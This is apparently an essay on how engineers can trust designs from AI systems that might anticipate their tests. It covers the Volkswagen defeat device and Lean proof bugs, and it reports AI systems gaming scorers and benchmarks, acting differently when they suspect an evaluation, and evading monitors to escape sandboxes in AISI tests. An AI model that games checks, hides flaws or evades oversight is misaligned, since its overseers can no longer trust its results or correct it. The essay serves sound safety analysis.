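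People can also insist on the simplest design that passes. There are fewer than 2³⁰¹ descriptions of 300 bits or less, so a designer who must stay within that length has at most 301 bits of choice, however large the acceptance set is. This restriction may reduce performance only slightly. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) cites evidence that when many models predict equally well, some are usually simple. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) reconcile the predictions of such models, then train a single interpretable model to reproduce the result. Their method reduced disagreement while keeping accuracy competitive, but engineers can't combine two bridge designs in this way.

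However, simplicity is also a score, and searching for it will bias the design. Backup parts and spare metal make a design more complicated, so the simplest bracket may have nothing to carry the load when a bolt breaks. Engineers should add any redundancy they want to the criteria before asking for simplicity.

A standard form removes choices that make no difference to how the design works. A designer who may number 1,000 components in any order has 1,000! options, or about 8,500 bits. Sorting the components by a fixed rule removes all of these bits without changing the device. Kahng and colleagues warn owners that renumbering can defeat a watermark, which is the result a reviewer would want. Zeroing every unused FPGA setting is just as easy. Standardising physical features is harder because it can change the design. If a rule allows beams only in steps of 10 millimetres, a beam that needs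 to be 41 millimetres deep becomes 50, and the engineers have to analyse the structure again.

Random choice can take a decision away from the designer, but it works poorly when applied as changes to a finished design. Kahng and colleagues tested such changes as an attack on their watermarks, swapping random pairs of nearby cells until the number of swaps equalled 10 per cent of the number of cells. This added 27 to 43 per cent to the wirelength, yet the watermarks remained easy to read. They acknowledge that placing all the cells from scratch would remove a mark, but assume that a thief would find this too expensive.

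A legitimate buyer may be able to afford to rerun the placement with its own random numbers, preferably using another supplier's program, so that the original designer no longer controls where the cells go. The buyer pays for the computing time and may get a slower chip. Rerunning the placement doesn't remove choices made at earlier stages, including any signature in the logic itself. If a tenth of all passing designs have a serious flaw, random choice will still pick a flawed one a tenth of the time.

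Finally, an independent party can choose among several designs that pass, but this limits the designer only a little. In the earlier example, choosing one design out of 16 settles 4 bits and leaves the other 1,996 to the designer. If all 16 share a hidden property, the chosen design will have it too. The independent party has more influence if it generates some of the candidates itself, but then it needs the same skills and tools as the designer, and people have to trust it with confidential plans.

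### Why nobody can show that the list is complete

A list of acceptance criteria is complete if people would be content to live with every design that meets them, once they knew everything about it. One bad design that passes is enough to prove a list incomplete. Proving a list complete would require an exact description of the designs people would be content with, and anyone who had that description could use it as the list. People can check the list against a longer specification, but then they have to ask whether the longer one left anything out.

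People can prove completeness for a narrow question. Equivalence checking, for example, leaves the designer no freedom over what a circuit computes, but it doesn't establish whether the original code describes what people need, which is again a question about G. G can also change after everyone has agreed on the criteria, as it did when NASA changed ST5's orbit.

Reviewers can estimate how much they have missed. Suppose two of them independently look for properties missing from a specification. One lists 12 and the other lists 10, with 6 on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, so probably found about half of all the missing properties. That suggests a total of about 20, of which the two have listed 16. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to overlook the same things, as de Havilland's engineers and the Air Registration Board did with the Comet.

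## When the designer is an AI system that can anticipate the tests

A property that every reviewer overlooks may do little harm if nothing pushed the design towards it. The evolutionary program that designed the ST5 antenna had no information about the test chamber, so it could not favour shapes that would perform well there and fail in orbit. Newer AI designers may have that information. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that these language models designed three working electronic devices from scratch before their release. The text such models learn from presumably includes published standards that describe many engineering tests in detail.

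### Three designers and one set of tests

Suppose 1 per cent of designs hide a serious flaw. The tests catch 90 per cent of flaws that arise by accident and never reject a sound design. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a design is flawed after it has passed:

P(flaw | pass) = P(pass | flaw) × P(flaw)/P(pass).

Out of 10,000 designs, 100 are flawed, and the tests catch 90 of these. The other 10 pass along with 9,900 sound designs, so the chance that a design is flawed after passing is 10/9,910, or about 0.1 per cent, down from 1 per cent before testing.

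That calculation assumes a blind search, in which the flaw doesn't affect the score. If the flaw raises the score, flawed designs will make up a larger share of the winners than of the candidates. For example, 20 per cent of the winners might have the flaw even if only 1 per cent of all candidates do. If tests catch 90 per cent of the flawed winners, a design that passes still has a 2.4 per cent chance of being flawed. If the tests rely on the same faulty simulator as the score, they may catch none, and the chance stays at 20 per cent.

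A designer that knows how people will judge its work, and has aims of its own, can defeat the tests without producing more flaws than a blind search. Suppose it produces 10,000 designs, of which 100 are flawed, and it chose each flaw so that the tests would miss it. All 100 flawed designs pass along with the 9,900 sound ones, so a design that passes still has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, the same as before testing.

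| Designer | Flawed before the tests | Flaws that the tests catch | Flawed after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind search | 1% | 90% | 0.1% |
| Search that exploits its score, with independent tests | 20% | 90% | 2.4% |
| Search that exploits its score, with tests that share the score's fault | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Designer that chooses flaws so as to pass | 1% | 0% | 1% |

Engineers will rarely know for certain whether an AI system is hiding flaws in its designs. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it always hides a flaw that will pass the tests, and that otherwise 1 per cent of its designs have accidental flaws, of which the tests catch 90 per cent. A design that passes then has about a 0.2 per cent chance of being flawed, with half of that risk coming from each source. Improving the tests to catch 99 per cent of accidental flaws lowers the risk only to about 0.11 per cent. Better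 tests of the same kind can never bring it below 0.1 per cent, because that is the chance that the system hides flaws such tests miss.

A long record of passes doesn't settle the question either. With these figures, an honest designer should fail about 9 tests in every 1,000. A designer that passed 1,000 in a row might be more careful than the engineers had assumed, or it might be good at hiding flaws.

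### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Human engineers have already built a product that could detect when it was being tested. For the model years 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met the limit on nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but far exceeded it on the road. The official test runs a car on rollers through a published sequence of speeds, and nobody steers. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of 18 September 2015, the engine software tracked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emission controls fully when these readings matched the official test and made them less effective the rest of the time.

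Researchers discovered the discrepancy by measuring the cars in ordinary driving. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned a team at West Virginia University, which fitted cars with portable instruments. The team's report, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), found that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit of 0.07 grams per mile, depending on the route, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Both cars had passed when tested on rollers. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the road, which made faulty instruments an unlikely explanation. The EPA later put the Volkswagens' emissions at 10 to 40 times the limit.

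Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator tested updated cars in 2015 and found only a limited improvement. The regulators then refused to approve the 2016 diesel models until Volkswagen explained the results, and the company admitted what the software did.

Repeating the laboratory test would have produced a pass every time. Portable instruments are less precise than laboratory ones, but the software did not recognise a drive on public roads as a test. The regulators used measurements, but they obtained the truth by also demanding an explanation and withholding approval until they got one.

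Volkswagen's engineers knew the test, had a motive to cheat on it, and controlled a machine that could sense its surroundings and change its behaviour. It is less clear how often an AI designer will meet all three conditions.

### AI systems that satisfied the checker

Developers have long known that a program may earn a high score in a way they did not intend. Simple evolutionary programs did so by exploiting faulty simulators, and the problem persists with language models. NIST, the American standards institute, says developers who train models by reward must design the tasks carefully to prevent this behavior, which they call reward hacking.

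In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented a system that combined language models with evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The company claimed that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outsiders could not verify the gains. Sakana then admitted that the system had found a weakness in how the evaluation code used memory, which let some kernels avoid the check for correct answers. The system could also exploit flaws in the benchmark's tasks. The company has since made the evaluation code more robust.

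An exploit of this kind can be very simple. Suppose a checker computes the right answer, releases the memory that holds it, then happens to give the same memory to the new program for its output. A program that does nothing will leave the right answer in place and finish extremely quickly.

Mathematicians had similar trouble with AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that also improved a circuit for Google's chips. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the programs that scored its answers instead of finding genuine solutions. Some of these programs were supposed to confirm that a condition held everywhere but checked it only at separate points. Others relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models.

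To see how separate points can mislead, suppose a function must be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, and the scoring program checks it at every hundredth. The function

f(x) = cos(200πx)

equals 1 at all 101 points that the program checks, and −1 halfway between each neighbouring pair. Engineers can trust a few tests of an amplifier because they know how fast its output can change with temperature. Here, f can change by as much as 628 for each unit of x, so half a hundredth is enough for a change of up to 3.1 by that bound. A function picked for other reasons would probably not fit the gaps so exactly, but a search that gains by being negative between the points has a reason to find one.

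AlphaEvolve can also cheat unreliable checkers without knowing it is cheating, because its search keeps whatever scores well. People therefore still have to design scoring programs that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics" (*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, 2026).

Recent language models can read a task and work out how someone might check it, so they don't have to find loopholes by chance. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which models use a computer's command line. Leading models could game 323 of them, or 16 per cent, when given only the task description. The researchers blame brittle, mostly handwritten checking programs, and propose pairing an AI system that attacks a checker with one that repairs it.

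The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often models try to cheat on tests without being asked to. Its evaluations give a model a simulated computer network and ask it to find a hidden sequence of characters by hacking, within stated rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in the analysis tried to cheat some of the time, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or probing the evaluation software. A language model reviewed the records and may have missed cases, so the rates are lower bounds. A configuration error had made one evaluation impossible to solve, and a model attempting it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

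More capable models did not consistently cheat more often, and AISI suspects that training methods matter more than ability. Asking the models about their cheating was not a reliable check, since they described it as wrong less than half the time and sometimes seemed to genuinely misunderstand the rules. But in some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. That is closer to anticipating a judge than anything Sakana reported, though AISI does not claim that the models intended to deceive anyone.

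Test writers are sometimes partly to blame when a model games their tests. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, found much more gaming where the problem statement was ambiguous. In one such problem, the expected answer was arbitrary, so a model could hardly pass without copying the answers into its program or changing the tests. A high rate of gaming on such problems is weak evidence about how a model would behave when given a clear specification.

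### Models that suspect a test

A designer or its product has to recognise a test to cheat on it as Volkswagen's cars did. AISI uses "evaluation awareness" for models that recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour as a result. Others use it for the recognition alone, which affects how the figures should be read.

Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, published in November 2026, comes close to measuring both. A blogger who writes as cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes the method. Investigators with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviewed transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour. A judge then gave each transcript a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice:

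| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

The scores depend on how the judge interprets those internal readings. cheema also complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model might have refused a harmful request it would otherwise have carried out, or merely been more thorough.

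AISI reported similar suspicion in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026). According to 凤凰网, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of the rounds of one pre-release test. This figure is higher than Anthropic's partly because a model can consider the question without acting on the answer. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

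A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not by itself show sabotage. These situations really were tests, so a model that suspected one was right. Tests can also look artificial, and a careful model may mention this just as a careful engineer would. By Bayes' rule, if an honest model and a dishonest one would both suspect a test 96 per cent of the time, their suspicion does not help tell them apart. But it does weaken good behaviour as evidence of honesty, because a dishonest model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over.

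There is some direct evidence that a model's behaviour can depend on whether it expects a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line that said the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 fell only from 57 to 53 per cent.

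The experiment took a couple of days and used one opening line in one environment, and its author calls it tentative. The model was also told about the benchmark instead of being left to notice it. The direction of the change is still worrying, because anyone who measured only the labelled version would have underestimated the shortcuts by a factor of about five. In another task with no such label, peralice found that Fable 5.2 still exploited a weakness in the scoring program.

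A model can also suspect that it is being tested when its actions affect real people. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people outside the exercise by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Here, suspicion of a test accompanied worse behaviour, so such suspicion doesn't always lead a model to hide bad behaviour from evaluators. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to think that nothing is real.

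AISI also measured whether models could avoid detection when researchers asked them to. The models had to break out of a restricted computing environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the most weakly protected environment, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of rounds, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16 per cent of all rounds. AISI tested a version with its safeguards turned off. These results show that the model can evade a monitor, but its refusals show that it will not always try when asked.

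Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article, that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), published before Mythos 5.2 came out, called unknown severe misalignment across a model's whole behaviour "very unlikely", but listed among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

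### Is an AI that only supplies designs safe?

One proposed answer is to let an AI system only suggest designs, while people review each one and decide whether to build it. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, defended a version of this under the name "tool AI". He compared it to a map program that calculates a route and leaves the driving to the user.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that such a system could be dangerous even if it had no aims and never acted. A powerful search looks through a huge number of possible plans for the one that best meets a stated criterion. If the criterion leaves out something people care about, the best plan may sacrifice it, perhaps in a way that nobody recognises. His precedents include Thompson's tone detector and the oscillator that turned out to be a radio. He adds that a search powerful enough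 to manage its own work, for example by obtaining more computing power, might start to act like an agent.

*Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, considers an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. It concludes that such a system might well be safer than an unrestricted one but could still be dangerous. An answer can change what people do, so a system with bad motives could cause harm through its answers.

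A defender of tool AI can reply that both of Bostrom's circuits were harmless. They exploited everything within reach, but that was only some silicon and a nearby computer's radio signals. A search for brackets can only return a bracket, and people can examine it before they use it. This reply is good for narrow tasks but weakens as the output becomes more powerful. The possible results of a search over computer programs, or over plans for running a company, include many that could do serious damage.

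The reply also assumes that people can judge what they receive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, denies this for the most important cases. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that an AI system more capable than people in some field will consider possibilities that they cannot check. The system's most valuable outputs are the ones people could not have produced, and for the same reason people cannot foresee everything those outputs will do.

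The best response to Yudkowsky's argument is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as with the factors of a number or a proof about software. But in both examples, someone can state exactly what counts as success. Equivalence checking can prove that a circuit computes what it should, but no program can check that a design has no bad consequences of any kind. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore stronger for broad plans than for parts with a precise specification.

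John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, describes how checking can fail without any deception. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020), someone asks a language model for a cheap, simple fusion generator to build in a garage. The design works as intended, and its owner publishes it. Nobody asked whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. The model would have answered yes, but nothing in the request prompted it to mention this. Every test of the generator was accurate, but none covered this risk, and the omission led to disaster.

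An obvious remedy is to ask the model, or a different one, what else could go wrong. This takes little effort and would probably have caught the problem in Wentworth's example, since people already know to worry about bombs. It works less well for harms outside people's experience, because they may not understand the answer or know how seriously to take it. If the model has aims of its own, they also have to consider whether it answered honestly.

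Eric Drexler, an engineer known for work on nanotechnology, is more optimistic. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that very capable AI need not be a single agent with lasting goals. Drexler expects many separate services, each given a bounded task with limited time and resources. One system can propose a design, others can look for faults in it, and others can test it. They can differ in training and information, and people can reward a critic for exposing a fault. Any one of these systems could spoil a conspiracy by refusing to cooperate.

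Suppose three critics work independently and each finds half of the flaws that a dishonest designer has hidden. Together they miss an eighth of the flaws, so the 1 per cent risk in the Bayes example falls to about 0.13 per cent. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that all the critics share the designer's blind spot and find none of the flaws, the risk is about 0.21 per cent, and adding more critics cannot bring it below 0.1 per cent.

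Shared blind spots are a difficulty for Drexler's proposal. Ron and colleagues found that programs by models from different companies often failed on the same inputs, even without the models conspiring. Companies are also moving away from bounded tasks. Taylor and colleagues note that developers increasingly use AI systems as agents that carry out long tasks with growing autonomy. Drexler's arrangement may well be safe, but people have to choose it even when a single agent with wide access would be quicker.

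Much of this disagreement depends on what the AI is designing. Drexler's approach seems sound for an amplifier, where the task is narrow and critics can measure the result. Yudkowsky's and Wentworth's arguments are harder to answer when the output is a large program or a technology that many people will copy, because nobody can list all the ways it might be used.

### Where the worry is weak

A passive part such as a bracket cannot detect a test and change its behaviour, as Volkswagen's cars did. It has no sensors, so it behaves the same way on a test rig as in service when the conditions are the same. A hostile designer who knew that the test stopped at 40,000 load cycles could still make a bracket that cracks after 50,000. But this would be an ordinary gap in the test programme, which reviewers can look for without knowing anything about the designer's motives.

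Limiting the designer's choices also helps. If an AI system can only pick one of 16 brackets, engineers can analyse all of them. If it can make thousands of free choices, it can hide a weakness in a combination of features that each look harmless.

A device that cannot sense its environment can distinguish a test from real use only if its inputs differ. For example, a digital circuit with some memory could recognise a test that always sends the same sequence of numbers, as Volkswagen's software recognised the speeds used in official tests.

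Finally, the designer may not know where the part will go. An amplifier sold to 1,000 customers is a poor way to harm one of them, because every copy would have the flaw. If each of the other 999 customers had even a 1 per cent chance of noticing it, the chance that none of them would is about 1 in 23,000. The designer has to be very uncertain about the tests for a pass to lower the risk much. If the designer predicts them correctly four times in five, a pass reduces the risk in the Bayes example only from 1 to 0.8 per cent.

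By these standards, NASA's antenna and McClelland's brackets give little cause for concern, because both are passive and came from ordinary search programs. Software that a language model writes for a known customer is much more worrying. Such software can often read the date, the name of the computer it runs on and everything its users type. It could behave correctly until it received one particular 64-bit number, which random testing at a billion tries a second would probably not find in 400 years. Theorists have also proved, under standard assumptions in cryptography, that a designer can modify some systems in ways that no practical test can detect.

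## Adding evidence that tests cannot give

A proof can rule out even a fault that only one 64-bit number triggers. Suppose a circuit receives a motor command x, must keep it between −10 and 10, and computes

y = min(max(x, −10), 10).

If x is below −10, y is −10. If x is above 10, y is 10. Otherwise y equals x, which is already within the limits. These three cases cover every possible x, so y is always within the limits.

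Proof is the strongest substitute for understanding, but it works only where people can state exactly what they want. Elsewhere, engineers can look for an explanation after the search finishes, ask someone else for a second design, or limit the damage the design can do.

### What a proof covers

A circuit that always outputs 0 also stays between −10 and 10, and so does one that reverses the motor when it receives a secret number. To rule out such circuits, engineers have to prove that y has the right value for every x, as equivalence checking does for a chip's logic.

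Larger proofs have the same weakness. By April 2026, ten AI agents had written a version of the compression software zlib, with proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. That theorem alone would also hold for a program that left the data unchanged and compressed nothing.

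*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent, which did not know about the proofs, tried to break this software. The agent ran it 105 million times on automatically generated inputs and found no memory faults in its code, but did find two faults that the proofs did not cover. One was in the part that reads archive files, which had no proofs. A 156-byte file with a stated content size of several exabytes could crash it. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses, which the proofs had assumed was correct. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps round to 23, so the program reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read far more into them.

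The kernel can be wrong too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem, and Lean accepted it. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, warns that any Lean proofs used to certify aircraft software or security products would need rechecking with a repaired version. Nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted the disproof. According to Lean's reference manual, Nanoda did not have the same bug, but the disproof also exploited an unrelated bug in Nanoda. An accidental mistake would rarely get past both checkers, but someone who studies both can write a false proof that does. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, expects AI systems to keep finding such bugs.

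Lean's developers fixed the kernel within days. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) then reported a different problem, in which Lean's compiled code and its logical definitions gave different answers for the same expression. The mismatch was enough to "prove" anything, but only in a proof that relies on the compiler. Lean lists that reliance among the proof's assumptions, so a careful reviewer could have noticed it.

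Lean provides a safer procedure for checking proofs from an untrusted author. The user writes the theorem in a separate file. A program builds the proof in a restricted environment, replays it in the kernel outside that environment, and confirms that it proves the user's theorem, not a similar one. The user still has to write the right theorem. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) argues that this step becomes the bottleneck as AI agents get better at writing code and proofs, and *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) treats it as the central problem of reliable AI programming.

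Few engineering requirements are as short and easy to check as a mathematical theorem. Trail of Bits notes that Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes 13 million lines, but the theorem itself fits in one, so people can check that the right statement was proved.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend this kind of assurance to AI systems that act in the world. They argue that tests struggle to rule out a system that recognises a test and behaves differently during it. Their proposal has three parts:

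- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings.
- **Safety specification:** a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a program that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

For example, suppose an AI system controls a heater in a tank. The tank is at 20 °C and must stay below 50 °C. Engineers don't know exactly how fast the heater warms the tank, but they are sure that it adds at most 2 degrees a minute. After 14 minutes, the temperature can be no higher than

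20 + 2 × 14 = 48 °C.

A verifier can therefore approve any plan that switches the heater off within 14 minutes, without examining how the AI system produced it. The guarantee holds if the true heating rate is 1.3 degrees a minute, but fails if a chemical reaction missing from the model also heats the tank.

Critics concentrate on that last possibility. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80 per cent of the risk. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library,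 says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that anyone who uses a world model must still show that it matches the world.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. The bound "at most 2 degrees a minute", for example, can be accurate without giving the exact rate. A monitor can also compare the model with measurements during use and hand control to a backup if they don't match.

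Moving the problem can help, because engineers can measure a heating rate far more easily than they can predict what a large neural network will do. But they first have to know which quantities matter and set limits on them, which is feasible for a tank but much harder for a requirement such as "do not harm people". Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds illustrate this with the difficulty of proving that a DNA sequence is harmless.

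Recent work has moved towards the easier cases. Ammann directs a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, that originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind such a verifier. In the programme's May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges timely international agreement less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for modelling and proof, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because a mathematical model can describe a program much more completely than a city or a human body. In an earlier American military programme, software with formal proofs withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes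 using AI systems to help prove that cryptographic code already in production is correct.

### Explanations found afterwards

Even when nobody can state the full requirement, engineers may be able to work out why a finished design performs well. The physicist Mario Krenn's work on machine-designed experiments is good evidence of how much they can come to understand and how slow the process is.

LIGO, the American observatory that first detected gravitational waves, sends laser light along arms four kilometres long and measures tiny changes in their length. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023; journal version 2025) describes Urania, a program that searches for better layouts. It starts with a grid of mirrors, lasers and other parts, described by up to several hundred numbers, and adjusts the numbers to improve the simulated sensitivity.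 Making a mirror fully transparent has the same effect as removing it, so these adjustments can change the layout as well as the settings. After about 1.5 million processor-hours, Urania found 50 designs (59 by the paper's own breakdown) that beat an optimised version of Voyager, LIGO's planned successor.

The researchers explained three of them in detail. They first simplified each design by making one part at a time as transparent or as reflective as possible, and kept the change if the sensitivity hardly fell. Even so, Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* reports that one design took months to understand. That design sent the light round an extra three-kilometre loop, probably using a method of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried.

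They also found that most of the designs they examined give each arm its own laser, whereas LIGO splits one laser beam between its two arms. One of them needs two 36-watt lasers instead of Voyager's single 152-watt laser.

Another design, intended for detecting exploding stars, depends on light pushing mirrors that weigh only 10 grams. If this explanation is right, the benefit should disappear when the mirrors are too heavy to move. The researchers simulated infinitely heavy mirrors to check. The signal was about a thousand times stronger with the 10-gram mirrors, while the noise was only slightly higher.

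Most of the collection remains unexplained. *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, from Krenn's institute, the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, describes many of the tricks as still "completely alien" to the researchers. Understanding a design also did not guarantee that it would work. The group found that heat in the mirrors would cause unacceptable noise in the simplified designs with very short light paths, so it raised the minimum path from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised the designs again. *Generative Optical Design*, from Caltech Experimental Gravity, lists several effects that the simulations still leave out, including noise from the systems that keep the mirrors aligned.

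One of Krenn's smaller designs has been through every stage. His team used another program to find a way to entangle two photons that had never met, so that they share one quantum state. The result looked so unlike the standard method from 1993 that Krenn was convinced it was wrong, but it was simpler and used an idea from a different area of optics. The team confirmed the result with a separate mathematical analysis, and in December 2024 physicists led from Nanjing University built the experiment and found that it worked.

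### When the designer supplies the explanation

Language models can generate explanations for their own designs, which could save months of work. Arlt, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models*, trained a model to write a short, readable program that generates the designs for a whole family of experiments. People can check the rule in such a program themselves by running it for a case they choose and simulating the result.

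An untrusted designer can write a false reason as easily as a true one, so a statement such as "this mirror reduces noise" is very weak evidence by itself. It becomes useful when it predicts the result of an experiment that someone else chooses.

Suppose reviewers think an explanation is as likely to be true as false, and they choose an experiment to test it. A true explanation always predicts the result correctly, while a false one does so one time in five. A correct prediction raises the odds that the explanation is true from 1:1 to 5:1, and a second, independent one raises them to 25:1. If the designer chooses the experiments instead, a false explanation may also predict every result correctly, in which case the odds stay at 1:1.

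A true explanation can also leave something out. A designer might correctly explain how an amplifier reaches its required power without mentioning that it interferes with a nearby radio. Reviewers can remove every part that the explanation doesn't account for and check whether the design still works, much as Krenn's group did. That would remove many parts that could have unmentioned effects, but it could also remove one that is needed only in conditions nobody simulated.

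### Asking for a second design

Another check is to have a separate team or program meet the same requirement without seeing the first design. With software, reviewers can run both versions on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, at least one version is wrong or the requirement is ambiguous.

For physical parts, reviewers can look for surprising differences between the AI system's design and a competent team's. If the AI system's bracket weighs 200 grams and the team can't get below 300, the AI system may have found a better shape, or it may have left out something the team included from habit, such as corrosion protection. The reviewers should find out which before they accept the lighter bracket.

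Agreement between two designs is weaker evidence than it looks, because both may contain the same mistake, as many of the programs in Ron and colleagues' trial did. Two copies of one untrusted system could also deliberately hide the same flaw. Engineers using conventional tools may produce a heavier or slower design, but they are less likely to repeat an AI system's mistakes.

### Limiting what the design can do

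People can also restrict a design in use if they don't fully trust it. For a controller, they can add a monitor and a simple backup that they do understand. The monitor hands control to the backup when the main controller is about to do something dangerous. ASTM F3269, an industry standard, describes this arrangement for aircraft with functions too complex to verify in the usual way.

Suppose a drone is flying towards a wall at 10 metres per second, and its backup controller can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs

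10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres

to stop. If the monitor takes 0.2 seconds to react and switch, the drone travels another 2 metres, so the monitor must act at least 12 metres from the wall. But an untrusted controller might speed up during those 0.2 seconds. If it can accelerate as hard as the backup can brake, the drone reaches 11 metres per second, covers 2.1 metres, and then needs 12.1 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore act at 14.2 metres.

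The engineers only need to make sure that the backup can still recover at each moment, without predicting the whole flight. They still have to trust the distance sensor, the brakes and the backup itself. The method also needs a safe state to return to. An airliner can't hover like a drone, so its backup must be able to fly the plane.

Physical limits require even less trust. A 2-amp fuse on a 12-volt supply keeps a circuit from drawing much more than 24 watts for long, whatever its logic does. The people who set the limit should build it themselves, outside the part the AI system designed.

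Redundancy can keep a system working after one part fails. This is one benefit of carrying two kinds of antenna, as the ST5 satellites did.

Staged deployment reduces the harm from an unexpected fault, because a flaw that appears in the first ten units does so before the next thousand are in use. It works poorly for faults that take years to develop or that a designer has set to appear on a certain date.

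Regular inspection can catch damage that grows slowly. If a crack takes 6,000 flights to grow from a detectable size to a dangerous one, inspections every 2,000 flights give three chances to find it. If each inspection finds 90 per cent of such cracks and the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a crack is 1 in 1,000. The misses are not independent if the crack is inside a printed part where inspectors can't see it, because every inspection will miss it.

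### Putting the evidence together

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) gives a general form for the main claim of such a case, which is that the system, within its defined scope, will do what people intend without unacceptable risk throughout its life.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend that the steps of the argument be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. "One bracket held 1,400 newtons, so these brackets are strong enough" is not deductive. A deductive version needs three premises:

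1. No load in service will exceed 1,000 newtons.
2. The tested bracket held 1,400 newtons.
3. Every bracket in service can hold at least five-sevenths of what the tested one held, in every direction and throughout its life.

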